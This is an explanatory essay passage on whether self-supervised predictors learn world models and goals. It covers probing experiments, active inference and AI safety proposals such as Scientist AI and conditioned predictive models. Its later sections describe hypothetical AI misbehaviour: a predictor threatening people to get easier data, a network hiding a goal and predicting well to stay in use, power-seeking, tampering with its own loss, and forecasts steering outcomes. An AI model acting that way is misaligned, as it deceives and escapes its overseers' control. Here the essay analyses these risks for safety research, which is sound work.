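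These results are consistent with the earlier finding that probes can read the Othello board from a transformer's activations. A network may represent the board but not rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues' transfer tests support this reading. When the new task was to say which colour had more pieces, the transformer trained on moves was 95.6 per cent accurate, and the one that started from random weights was 75.4 per cent accurate. The network had evidently learned something useful about the board by predicting moves.

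For orbits, the state is continuous, so the researchers compared how far apart the answers were instead of whether they matched. The transformer often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

### Changing the coordinates and the window

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. The 7,000 tokens for a coordinate start training with random representations, so the transformer has to learn from the data which tokens are neighbours in space. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the model Vafa and colleagues had released, to predict the coordinate each token stood for, and got an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the coordinates the model had learned, it broke up into four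 fuzzy clouds. The force between two bodies depends on the distance between them, which the model cannot calculate without accurate positions.

They studied how such maps form by training small transformers on sine waves. The map's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. By this formula, using ten times as many bins requires about 14 times as much data for a map of the same quality.

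The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers and score its predictions by squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues explain why. When the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, but kept the target exact:

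L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here r is the planet's position, ε is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. With moderate noise, the continuous version predicted better than the best token version at every amount of data tested.

The improved network had learned Kepler's description. When it could look back over 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted its attention to the last two positions, the R² for forces rose to about 0.999 and the R² for ellipses fell to about 0.9.

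Newton's laws explain why the window matters. For short time steps,

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM(rₜ/‖rₜ‖³)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute that pull in some form to predict well, but one given 100 can instead fit a curve to them and extend it.

The long window also gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lower prediction error in this experiment would therefore have meant choosing the one that fitted ellipses over the one that computed forces.

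Liu and colleagues' reply answers only part of the original challenge. They gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of our sun. A window of two positions would not be enough for that data, because a star's pull cannot be worked out from two positions alone. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes and did not run the inductive bias probe. They suspect that a network that represents forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

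### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a model by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes the whole network and may destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to predict force from the frozen transformer's activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of the planet's speed and distance, but not of mass.

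Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict simulated supernovae, and all of them predicted poorly. A linear probe on a frozen network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, apparently by teaching the network the answer from scratch.

The frozen transformer still represented force only roughly. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and the average error was about 25 per cent. Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but the 9,000 systems used to derive the five strange formulas had stars of many masses. The two groups also measured different things. Probing a frozen network is the better way to find out what it learned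 from prediction, but developers who plan to fine-tune a model need to know what survives fine-tuning, and very little did here.

### How much the objective decides

Liu and colleagues credit their results to simple architectural choices, but only the window is clearly an architectural choice. Replacing tokens with continuous coordinates also replaced cross-entropy with squared error, and the added noise changed the training data. Their cleanest evidence is the comparison between windows, where the task and the form of loss stayed the same and the window determined whether the network represented ellipses or forces more accurately. The lattice results are also evidence that architecture has a large effect, since the LSTM scored well above the transformer after the same training. In Othello, however, the LSTM had no such advantage.

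Changing the objective can help too. Teoh and colleagues kept the transformer's architecture but added a second prediction task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They proved that if both predictions are perfect, the internal state must be a belief state, meaning that it contains enough information to predict the future. Predicting tokens alone does not guarantee this in a transformer. Even with both tasks, though, the information may not take the form of a simple law.

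Latent prediction does not reliably produce accurate dynamics in practice either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, including LeWM, which learns purely by latent prediction. They concluded that none of the three solved its task by accurately modelling how the environment changes. In a separate demonstration, they added errors to a simulator's predictions of the next state. A probe still read the current state perfectly, but the controller that relied on those predictions performed worse and worse. Good probe scores for position or force are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the right law.

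What a network learns also depends on what it is trained to predict. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities whose coordinates they never saw. Networks trained on distances formed differently shaped internal maps from networks trained on angles, even though the cities, architecture and loss were the same. Park then took a network trained on all seven kinds of question and introduced 100 invented cities using one kind at a time. The network could use the new cities in the other tasks when the new questions were about angles, but not when they were about distances.

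In the orbit experiments, training for accurate prediction ruled out models that predict badly, but it did not single out Newton's law among those that predict well. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew that the law needs only the current and previous positions. Researchers looking for an unknown law would not know this, and prediction error alone would have led them to the longer window.

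## The case from predictive processing that watching is not enough

The networks in the orbit experiments learned from records of planets and could not act on the planets to see what happened. Supporters of predictive processing think this limitation matters a great deal. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, two of the theory's main developers, argue that a system has to act on the world to understand it, even though their theory makes brains look much like self-supervised networks.

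### How a brain might predict

According to the theory, the visual part of the brain is a stack of levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and sends the prediction down. The lower level compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends back only the difference, called the prediction error. The higher level then adjusts its estimate until the error is as small as possible. Over longer periods, the same errors change the connections between neurons, so later predictions start out more accurate.

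Predictive processing would explain why many neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond their own small patch of the scene. In nature, a short piece of edge is usually part of a longer edge. A higher level, which covers more of the scene, therefore predicts a long line correctly and leaves little error for these neurons to signal, while a short line produces a larger error. In a simulated hierarchy that learned from photographs, 28 of 32 error-signalling neurons behaved this way. Only 5 of them still did when the feedback from above was switched off.

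Some errors deserve more attention than others, because the senses are not always reliable. The theory measures reliability by precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose a brain estimates that a ball is 10 metres away, and the eyes then indicate 14. The new estimate is the average of the two, weighted by their precisions p₁ and p₂:

estimate = (p₁ × 10 + p₂ × 14) / (p₁ + p₂)

If the first estimate has a precision of 1 and the daylight observation has a precision of 3, the combined estimate is (1 × 10 + 3 × 14)/4 = 13 metres. If dusk lowers the observation's precision to 1/3, the combined estimate is 11 metres. The error is 4 metres in both cases, but it moves the estimate by 3 metres in daylight and by 1 metre at dusk. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) explains that errors drive learning when their weight is high and have little effect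 when it is low.

A loss that sums squared pixel errors has no precision weights, which is one reason leaves can dominate it. A brain that had learned how erratic leaves are could discount errors about them and still follow the ball. But precision measures reliability rather than importance, so it would not favor the ball over the garden fence, which is even easier to predict.

### Free energy

Friston put the theory in a more general form, in which brains minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, describe it as a kind of generalised prediction error. It is the difference between two terms, complexity and accuracy:

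F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Here o is an observation and s is the hidden state behind it. The belief about s is p(s) before the observation and q(s) after it. The first term, complexity, measures how much the belief has changed. The second, accuracy, is the log probability of the observation given each state, averaged over the new belief.

The hidden switch described earlier provides a simple case. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and an observer who starts with even odds sees a 1. Three possible reactions have these values:

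| New belief in state A | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the evidence) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (follows Bayes' rule) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 (jumps to certainty) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

In this example, ignoring the evidence gives the same free energy as overreacting to it. Free energy is lowest, at 0.693, for the belief that Bayes' rule gives. This value is −ln 0.5, the surprise of seeing a symbol that had a probability of one half, and free energy can never be lower than this surprise.

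A language model's cross-entropy loss measures surprise in the same way. So far, then, nothing in the theory distinguishes a brain from a network trained on recorded data.

### Acting to make a prediction come true

In the theory of active inference, an organism can reduce a prediction error by changing either its prediction or what it observes. Di Paolo and colleagues give the example of body temperature. Someone getting cold could remove the error by expecting to be cold, but the body keeps predicting about 37 °C and shivers, and the person may ask for a blanket.

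Precision can explain why the prediction stays where it is. If the estimate of 10 had a precision of 99 and the observation of 14 a precision of 1, the estimate would move only to 10.04. Nearly all of the error would remain until some action changed the observation, so the prediction would work like a goal.

To choose between actions, an agent has to evaluate observations that it has not yet made. For this, the theory uses expected free energy:

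G = −(expected information gain) − E[ln P(o | C)]

C stands for the agent's preferences, written as probabilities, so the agent gives a high probability to outcomes it likes. The agent takes the action with the lowest G. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls the two parts of G epistemic value and pragmatic value. Beren Millidge and colleagues, quoted in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), describe the agent as supposing that it has achieved its goals and inferring which actions it most probably took.

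Suppose a hungry woman sits in a dark room, and the kitchen next door is equally likely to contain food or nothing. Her preferences give a probability of 0.95 to eating and 0.05 to staying hungry. If she stays, she will certainly be hungry and learn nothing, so G is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. If she goes, she will find out whether there is food, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69, and half the time she will eat. The average of −ln 0.95 and −ln 0.05 is 1.52, so G is 1.52 − 0.69 = 0.83. An agent without preferences would give each outcome a probability of 0.5.

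| Agent and situation | G for staying | G for the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers eating, doesn't know if there is food | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| Prefers eating, knows there is food | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| No preferences, doesn't know if there is food | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| No preferences, knows there is food | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The agent without preferences goes to the kitchen while it has something to learn there. Once it knows about the food, it has no reason to prefer either room. Goals enter the calculation only through C, the agent's preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point in general terms. Minimising free energy fits an agent's beliefs to its surroundings, but it also leads the agent towards outcomes it values only if the agent has preferences.

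A network trained only to predict films has no preference term (C) in its loss and no actions to compare. If it predicts a film of a ball breaking a window as well as one of the ball stopping in the grass, its loss is the same for both.

### What a passive model would lack

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and Clark, applied these ideas to AI in *Generating meaning* (2024). They argue that when an animal intervenes in the world, the result tests the model that predicted it, and they consider such constant testing "essential to the development of genuine understanding". Generative AI systems, in their account, learn their models passively and never run these tests.

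An action can distinguish between processes that prediction alone cannot, if they would lead to different observations after the action. Suppose again that in every film of the lawn, the leaves lean left just before the ball rolls back. The leaves may push the ball, or the wind may move both. Both explanations fit all the films, so a predictor can adopt either with the same loss. A child who bends the leaves by hand can tell which is right, because the ball will roll back only if the leaves push it.

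In a sequel, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and Friston put more weight on bodies and on the choice of data. Organisms sense their own hunger and temperature, and so learn what is good or bad for them. Their models of the world include these values from the start, and need to support useful action more than to be accurate in every detail. Organisms also choose what they learn from, if only by moving their eyes, whereas a network in training has no control over its training data. Ramstead and colleagues go further and argue that the models in active inference are systems for controlling behaviour rather than maps of the world.

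This offers a reason for a learner to represent the ball better than the leaves. A child who wants to catch the ball has to track it. But this depends on the learner's needs, and a caterpillar would do better to track the leaves. If needs shape representations in this way, letting a machine act would not by itself make its representations human-aligned. Its body and preferences would also have to resemble ours in the relevant respects.

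A text predictor learns about things that matter to people, but Di Paolo and colleagues argue that its knowledge is second-hand, because any facts it recovers about the world still rest on the experience of people with bodies. Pezzulo and colleagues ask in the sequel whether a book about carpentry would teach an AI how to make a chair.

LeCun observes that babies learn a good deal by watching, which seems to count against the claim that watching is not enough. Supporters of active inference can answer that babies choose where to look, so their watching is not passive. Di Paolo and colleagues also mention that three-month-olds learned to recognise an adult's grasping actions after handling toys themselves with Velcro mittens.

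The phrase "genuine understanding" weakens the argument because it does not specify what a system without such understanding would fail to do. In the sequel, Pezzulo and colleagues also concede that agency might turn out to be unnecessary with large and varied enough data, and that for many practical purposes it may not matter how a robot acquired its skills. They add that a system that learns only from human-made material may be unable to go beyond what people know and express. Sutskever expects otherwise, and the limit would apply much less to raw video, which records a great deal that nobody has described.

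### Other people's experiments

Text also contains the results of many interventions. A repair manual describes what happens when someone loosens a screw, and a laboratory report describes what the researchers changed and what followed. If a gardener writes that she tied back the leaves and the ball still rolled back, a reader learns what the child learned by touching the leaves. Films also show people pushing, dropping and breaking things. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) expect language models to learn about the world because language reflects it.

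Records of other people's actions teach less about cause and effect than one's own actions do when the records omit people's reasons for acting. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a model that predicts medical notes may learn that the drug often comes before death. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and the model can learn from their published results too. But a passive learner still depends on someone having tried the right thing and written it down. The argument from predictive processing is therefore stronger for questions that nobody has yet tested than for ordinary causes and effects.

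### The dark-room problem

Active inference has to explain why people do anything at all. If brains only minimise prediction error, a dark and silent room should be the ideal place to live. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discussed this puzzle, and *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived it as a challenge to the whole theory.

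Hunger alone doesn't explain why an agent that only minimizes prediction error would leave a dark room, because hunger is predictable. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who could predict everything that would happen to him there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If he predicts his starvation accurately, eating would not reduce his prediction error.

Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. A person expects to be fed and to move about, so a long stay in a dark room is surprising even if the input is constant. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the uncertainty of the agent's states, from H[S | m], their uncertainty given the agent's model m. Evolution may have supplied some of the expectations in m, such as an aversion to thirst, and a bat would have different expectations from a person.

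Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) add in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises error over the long term will explore, because what it learns improves its later predictions. In the kitchen example, the agent without preferences leaves the dark room once out of curiosity, but curiosity cannot make it eat. According to Sun and Firestone, Clark himself accepts that exploring for a later benefit does not account for every reason people have to leave dark rooms.

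Predictive processing therefore relies heavily on the agent's expectations about itself, and Sun and Firestone object that these can explain anything. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied to Skinner that such an explanation is either false or trivially true.

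The equation for G supports their complaint. For almost any behaviour, one can choose preferences C that give it the lowest expected free energy, so G rules out very little unless researchers establish C independently of the behaviour they want to explain.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that researchers can do this. Once someone specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, they say, everything else has to follow from minimising long-term error. They also describe how goals change. A hunger striker's beliefs about a cause temporarily have more precision than the prediction of being fed, and a child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz may revise that belief after poor results. They add that ordinary explanations are often just as circular, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

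The reply shows that the theory could be tested, but the hunger striker is a poor example of how. Without a separate measure of each belief's precision, an observer can only infer that precision from the striker's refusal to eat. Klein makes the related criticism that a theory of the brain must both fit behaviour and describe mechanisms that a brain could run within its limits of space, speed and energy.

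Seth and colleagues, who support the theory, value its most general principle, the free-energy principle, for the testable hypotheses it leads to, whether or not the principle itself can be proved or falsified. *The Problems with Prediction* describes a dispute over whether predictive processing explains how living things maintain themselves or only some functions of the brain. Experiments can test the claim that errors travel up through the visual cortex whichever side is right, but the argument about passive AI depends on the broader claims about bodies and needs.

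### A latent-prediction loss as free energy

A robot's preferences are easier to explain, because somebody had to supply them. In the robot version of V-JEPA 2, they come from an image of the desired result. In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) worked out when such a system meets the mathematical definition of active inference.

They begin with a version of free energy in which the accuracy term becomes the information that the representation Z carries about the input X:

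F⁺ = D_KL[q ‖ p] − I(Z; X)

This differs from the earlier formula by an amount that does not depend on the network. Next, they treat the encoder's output as if it contained a small, fixed amount of Gaussian noise. If the predictor's forecast is also Gaussian, with variance σ², the first term becomes a constant plus

‖ẑ − z‖² / 2σ²

where z is the encoder's output and ẑ the prediction of it. This is the squared-error form of latent prediction. With the noise fixed, I(Z; X) rises and falls with the entropy of Z, which measures how widely the outputs spread out across different inputs. The part of the loss that prevents collapse therefore takes over the role of accuracy.

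The derivation depends on how the loss prevents collapse. VICReg, an older method, uses only the variances and correlations of the outputs. It gives outputs spread evenly through a cube the same score as a round Gaussian cloud with the same variances, although their entropy is about 0.18 nats lower per dimension. VICReg's score is only an upper limit on the entropy, so training can raise the score without adding information. SIGReg, the Gaussian term Balestriero and LeCun proposed in LeJEPA, acts on the whole distribution. A round Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given total variance, so if SIGReg succeeds completely, the loss equals the free energy apart from constants and scaling.

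The noise is only a mathematical device, since real JEPAs add none. The match is exact only with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't cover V-JEPA 2, because that model uses neither squared error nor SIGReg. LeWM, one of the systems Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, uses SIGReg and is the closest match. Their results therefore suggest that a loss that approximates free energy doesn't guarantee an accurate model. Arnez and Gomez-Villa left experiments to later work.

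The goal appears only when the system plans. If z_g is the representation of the desired result and z_τ the predicted representation at step τ, the preference term is proportional to

‖z_τ − z_g‖²

Minimising this distance is useful only if distances between representations match distances in the world. Arnez and Gomez-Villa rely on a proof that they match when the encoder has as many dimensions as the world has latent variables, but LeWM's encoder has 192, far more than its simple tasks require. Some planners also use disagreement among several predictors to estimate part of the information gain. But no current JEPA planner computes the term that rewards actions for leading to more varied future states. A planner with only the goal term would not be rewarded for looking into the kitchen before its goal was to find food.

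Philosophers disagree about whether a preference that an engineer writes down could give a machine a real stake in anything. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that minimising expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own standard of success. It also considers the objection that such a system would only model an autonomous agent, and that a real one might need a material body.

### Language models as unusual agents

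Kulveit and colleagues reject the idea that language models are fundamentally passive. They compare training on text to perception, and a deployed model's outputs to actions. People publish those outputs, follow the plans in them and feed them into other software, and some of the effects end up in text that later models learn from. In 2023, they thought the main difference between a language model and a living agent was that this loop was slow and mostly open. New models appeared about once a year, and little of a model's effect on the world showed up in its successor's training data.

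A text predictor's input also differs from an animal's. Kulveit and colleagues liken it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between speakers, years and places. The listener would have to take fictional worlds as seriously as current events, which may be one reason language models state falsehoods as facts. When a model writes, its own words become part of its input in the same form as everyone else's, so a person in its position could not tell their own actions from outside events.

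They expected developers to let models learn from the effects of their own outputs, for instance by training them on conversations with users or by updating them continuously. Models might then become more aware of themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security screens could wave a hand to see which one shows them. They might also learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

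Whether that would follow depends on what a goal is. Van de Cruys and colleagues see no essential difference between goals and predictions. If they are right, a predictor could acquire something like goals once its outputs influence its inputs, without anyone adding a preference term. If preferences are a separate ingredient, as the equation for G suggests, that influence would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues also do not explain how training would reward a model for influencing the world. Ordinary training on text adjusts a model to fit the text it receives, but does not reward it for having made that text easier to predict.

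## The case that a pure predictor has no goals of its own

Ordinary training on text does not reward a model for helping its developers. Suppose that p gives the true probability of each possible next word and q gives the model's. The average cross-entropy loss is

average of L = H(p) + D_KL(p ‖ q)

The model cannot change the first term, which is the uncertainty of the text, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. The data therefore determine the best possible predictor, and the formula does not depend on what anyone wants.

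People who think that a pure predictor has no goals argue that prediction supplies knowledge and that goal alignment has to come from how people use it. They start from a difference between prediction and reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a numerical reward for the system to collect. A coastguard and a smuggler with the same records of fog and tides would want the same forecasts, though one plans to make arrests and the other to avoid them. If they used reinforcement learning, they would choose opposite rewards.

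The formula supports only a limited conclusion. It determines the best answers for inputs that occur in the data, but not for other inputs, as the sceptics' argument about shortcuts implies. Developers' aims also influence which data they collect. In latent prediction, the encoder produces its own targets, so the data do not determine a single best model, although the loss still has no term for anyone's aims.

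### Oracles and simulators

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed building a very capable AI by self-supervised learning alone and using it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. People might ask it how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. One worry was that such a system would try to get data that was easier to predict, perhaps by threatening people until they fed it files full of zeros. Byrnes replied that gradient descent corrects the model for guesses it has already made, which doesn't encourage it to seek easier files.

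He soon found a gap in this reply. Suppose developers ask the model for a promising solar-cell material and then train it on articles about whatever it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, a model that judges an answer by how plausible the whole sequence looks, including the later articles, might name hematite. This would be a mistake, because confusing articles about pyrite are not evidence against pyrite, but a system that relies on rough heuristics could make it. Training a model to predict each word from the earlier ones does not encourage this mistake.

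By 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes expected further learning to correct errors of this kind. He had given up on the oracle mainly because he thought that prediction alone would probably not produce general intelligence, and that reinforcement learning was also needed. The predictor would then be one part of an agent, and proving that part harmless would be "an infinitesimal step" towards proving the whole agent harmless.

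In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, more like the laws of physics than like a person. The same physical laws govern a thief and the policeman chasing him, and favour neither. A text predictor can likewise continue a story about both, and it will write the thief's capture as readily as his plans. Janus concluded that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to its own.

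If that is right, a model without goals can still produce dangerous text. For example, a reader could poison someone by following a convincing plan that the model wrote in the voice of a poisoner.

### Asking a predictor for useful work

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) accepts janus's conclusion and works out how people might use such a model safely. In this account, the model treats a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists, infers what kind of world would contain that text, and predicts what else that world would contain. To get good research, a user could therefore supply the opening of a report by an excellent research group.

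In one test of this method, GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution existed. When the prompt also said that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, GPT-3.5 wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second answer only claimed success, which shows the method's weakness. A user can ask for a text that looks like a solution but can't specify that it must be one. GPT-3.5 had also been trained further as an assistant, so this was not a clean test of a pure predictor.

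A more serious difficulty is that an impressive text may be evidence that an AI wrote it. In 1990, two exceptional human players were the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game, but by 2022 the source was almost certainly a computer. A user who requests research beyond what people could produce may therefore get a prediction of what an advanced AI would write, and that AI might be trying to mislead its readers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the method would then be safe only if future AIs were going to be safe anyway. They recommend asking for no more than some group of people could achieve, and describing circumstances in which an AI is unlikely to be the author.

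### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer who co-wrote the paper on linear probes, doubts that ordinary text prediction stays free of goals. He thinks a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the theory.

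Their first change is to the data. Before training, a program would turn every source into statements that are either true or false. A web page that calls the Earth flat would become a record that its author made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter as facts. The model would then have to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and always consider that a claim might be true. Users could later ask whether the claim is true, instead of what a person would say about it.

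The second change is to train the model toward the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward, rank or select versions of the model based on what happens after people see the model's answers. The model can still predict those consequences, including the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the consequences of its answers.

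A separate program, the guardrail, filters the predictor's answers. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a harm the developers have specified, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. Aims enter the system through the guardrail, where people can inspect them.

So far, Scientist AI is a specification. The 2026 paper reports no trained system, and it gives only the requirements for the program that would rewrite the data. Bengio nonetheless told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year.

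### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 if the published forecast of its failure is below 0.3, and with probability 0.9 otherwise, because a high forecast makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 would then both be accurate, so accuracy would not determine which one a model gives, even if the model had complete information about the bank and its customers.

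Bengio and colleagues write the condition for an accurate published forecast as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here y is the bank's failure, x is the background information, and Q is the model's estimate. The "do" expression means that someone publishes the forecast q. The forecast must therefore equal the model's estimate of the probability that the bank fails once q is public. This equation may have several solutions, as it does for the bank, or none. If a forecast of 0.3 or more led the government to rescue the bank, so that the two probabilities were swapped, every forecast would be wrong. The forecast with the smallest error would be 0.3, which is 0.25 too high.

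Whether training encourages a model to exploit its influence depends on where the outcomes come from. Write θ for the model's internal numbers, ℓ for its loss on outcome y, and p for the probability of that outcome. If the forecasts affect the outcomes, p depends on θ as well, and the slope of the average loss has two parts:

∇L = Σ p_θ(y) ∇ℓ_θ(y) + Σ ℓ_θ(y) ∇p_θ(y)

Following the first part improves the forecast for the outcomes as they are. Following the second makes outcomes with a low loss more likely by changing the world to fit the forecast. When the outcomes are already on record, as they usually are for language models, p does not depend on θ and the second part is zero. Byrnes calls this postdiction, because a model like GPT-3 guesses words that somebody wrote long before.

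The second part returns if developers let the model learn by trial and error from forecasts that people act on, or keep whichever version scored best after publication. For the bank, publishing 0.05 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.20, and publishing 0.9 gives 0.33. Selection by score would favour the forecast that saves the bank, but only by luck. If a panic made failure 99 per cent likely, publishing 0.99 would give an average cross-entropy of 0.06, and selection would favour the forecast that ruins the bank. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned more generally that highly predictable worlds are not usually good ones, since living people, for example, are harder to predict than dead ones.

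Retraining on new data can also produce self-fulfilling forecasts, even though no training step rewards them. Suppose a model first forecasts a 0.4 chance that banks of this kind will fail. Customers panic, nine in ten of these banks fail, and a model retrained on the results forecasts 0.9 from then on. If the first forecast had been 0.2, the retrained model would have settled at 0.05.

Byrnes describes a similar drift in a model that predicts share prices. People secretly watch the model's predictions, buy the shares it predicts will rise, and ignore those it predicts will fall. Their purchases push prices up, so its predictions of a rise tend to come true and its predictions of a fall are wrong more often. The model gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy he suggests is to give the model data on the purchases, so that it can learn why the prices rose.

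Bengio and colleagues let the data for a later training run include the consequences of past forecasts as ordinary observations. The data stay fixed during each run, which removes the incentive to steer outcomes. The bank forecasts could still drift from one run to the next unless the data also record which forecasts people saw.

Removing the incentive does not determine how a model will behave when asked about the future. Hubinger and colleagues note that historical data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast changed the outcome, or in which it should have but did not. Training therefore neither rewards nor discourages the model for taking its own influence into account. A model that has learned from people's writing about self-fulfilling forecasts might apply that reasoning to its own forecasts.

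One way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. That question has a single answer for the bank, though publishing the answer may make it wrong. People could make the question realistic by committing in advance to ignore some forecasts, chosen at random. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is enough when other predictive systems exist, because those systems may anticipate the forecast and influence people even if nobody reads the original.

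Scientist AI leaves the choice to the program around the predictor. That program must follow written rules that people can audit. It could publish whichever accurate forecast has the lower predicted harm. For the bank, it would publish 0.05. This is a deliberate and reasonable attempt to influence events, but it depends on the developers having specified the right harm.

### Whether a predictor could develop goals

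A network with a goal other than prediction, and enough understanding of its situation, could in principle predict well during training because doing so would help it stay in use. Similarly, a clerk who plans to rob a bank may do her job perfectly until she is trusted with the keys. The loss depends only on outputs, so it would not distinguish such a network from a pure predictor.

A model trained only to predict might still develop goals of its own. People plan, so a model that predicts their writing well probably needs some ability to work out plans. Training might then connect that ability to a goal of the model's own. The goal could be low loss over the long run, in which case the model might accept a poor guess now to make later guesses easier. It could also have nothing to do with prediction.

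Hubinger and colleagues think predictors are less likely than other advanced systems to pursue a hidden goal while pretending to pursue the one they were trained for. Their argument assumes that training favours simple solutions. A goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated even for a system that understands the world, so training might instead produce a network that has a simpler goal and uses its knowledge to work out what its trainers want to see. Predicting the next word is already a simple goal, so a network that only pretended to have it while pursuing another would be little simpler.

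They also describe a weakness in this argument. A predictor needs some internal rule for which data it is predicting, and the rule has to cover situations that never arose in training. The rule might be "whatever appeared on these websites between 2015 and 2022", but that takes some detail to specify. A network that pursued power could work out which output served it best in each new situation, and this might be simpler. Nobody knows how to measure the relevant kind of simplicity in a large network, so the argument gives a reason to hope that a predictor will have no goals of its own, but doesn't show how likely that is.

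Gradient descent also provides some reassurance that a predictor won't learn to tamper with its own recorded loss. Suppose a model stumbled on a way to lower that number by disturbing the computer's memory. Trial and error would keep the trick because it works. Gradient descent calculates its changes from the network's intended operations, so, as Byrnes explains, it would be as likely to drop the trick as to develop it. This does not rule out a hidden goal that leaves the recorded loss alone.

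Bengio and colleagues try to bound the risk. They group all possible predictors by their loss and consider what share of each group is dangerous, meaning that it would cause a specified harm despite the guardrail. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. The proof is short, but it is difficult to show that both numbers are small.

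For R, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and for 100 users to be severely harmed, it would have to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns for each user. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

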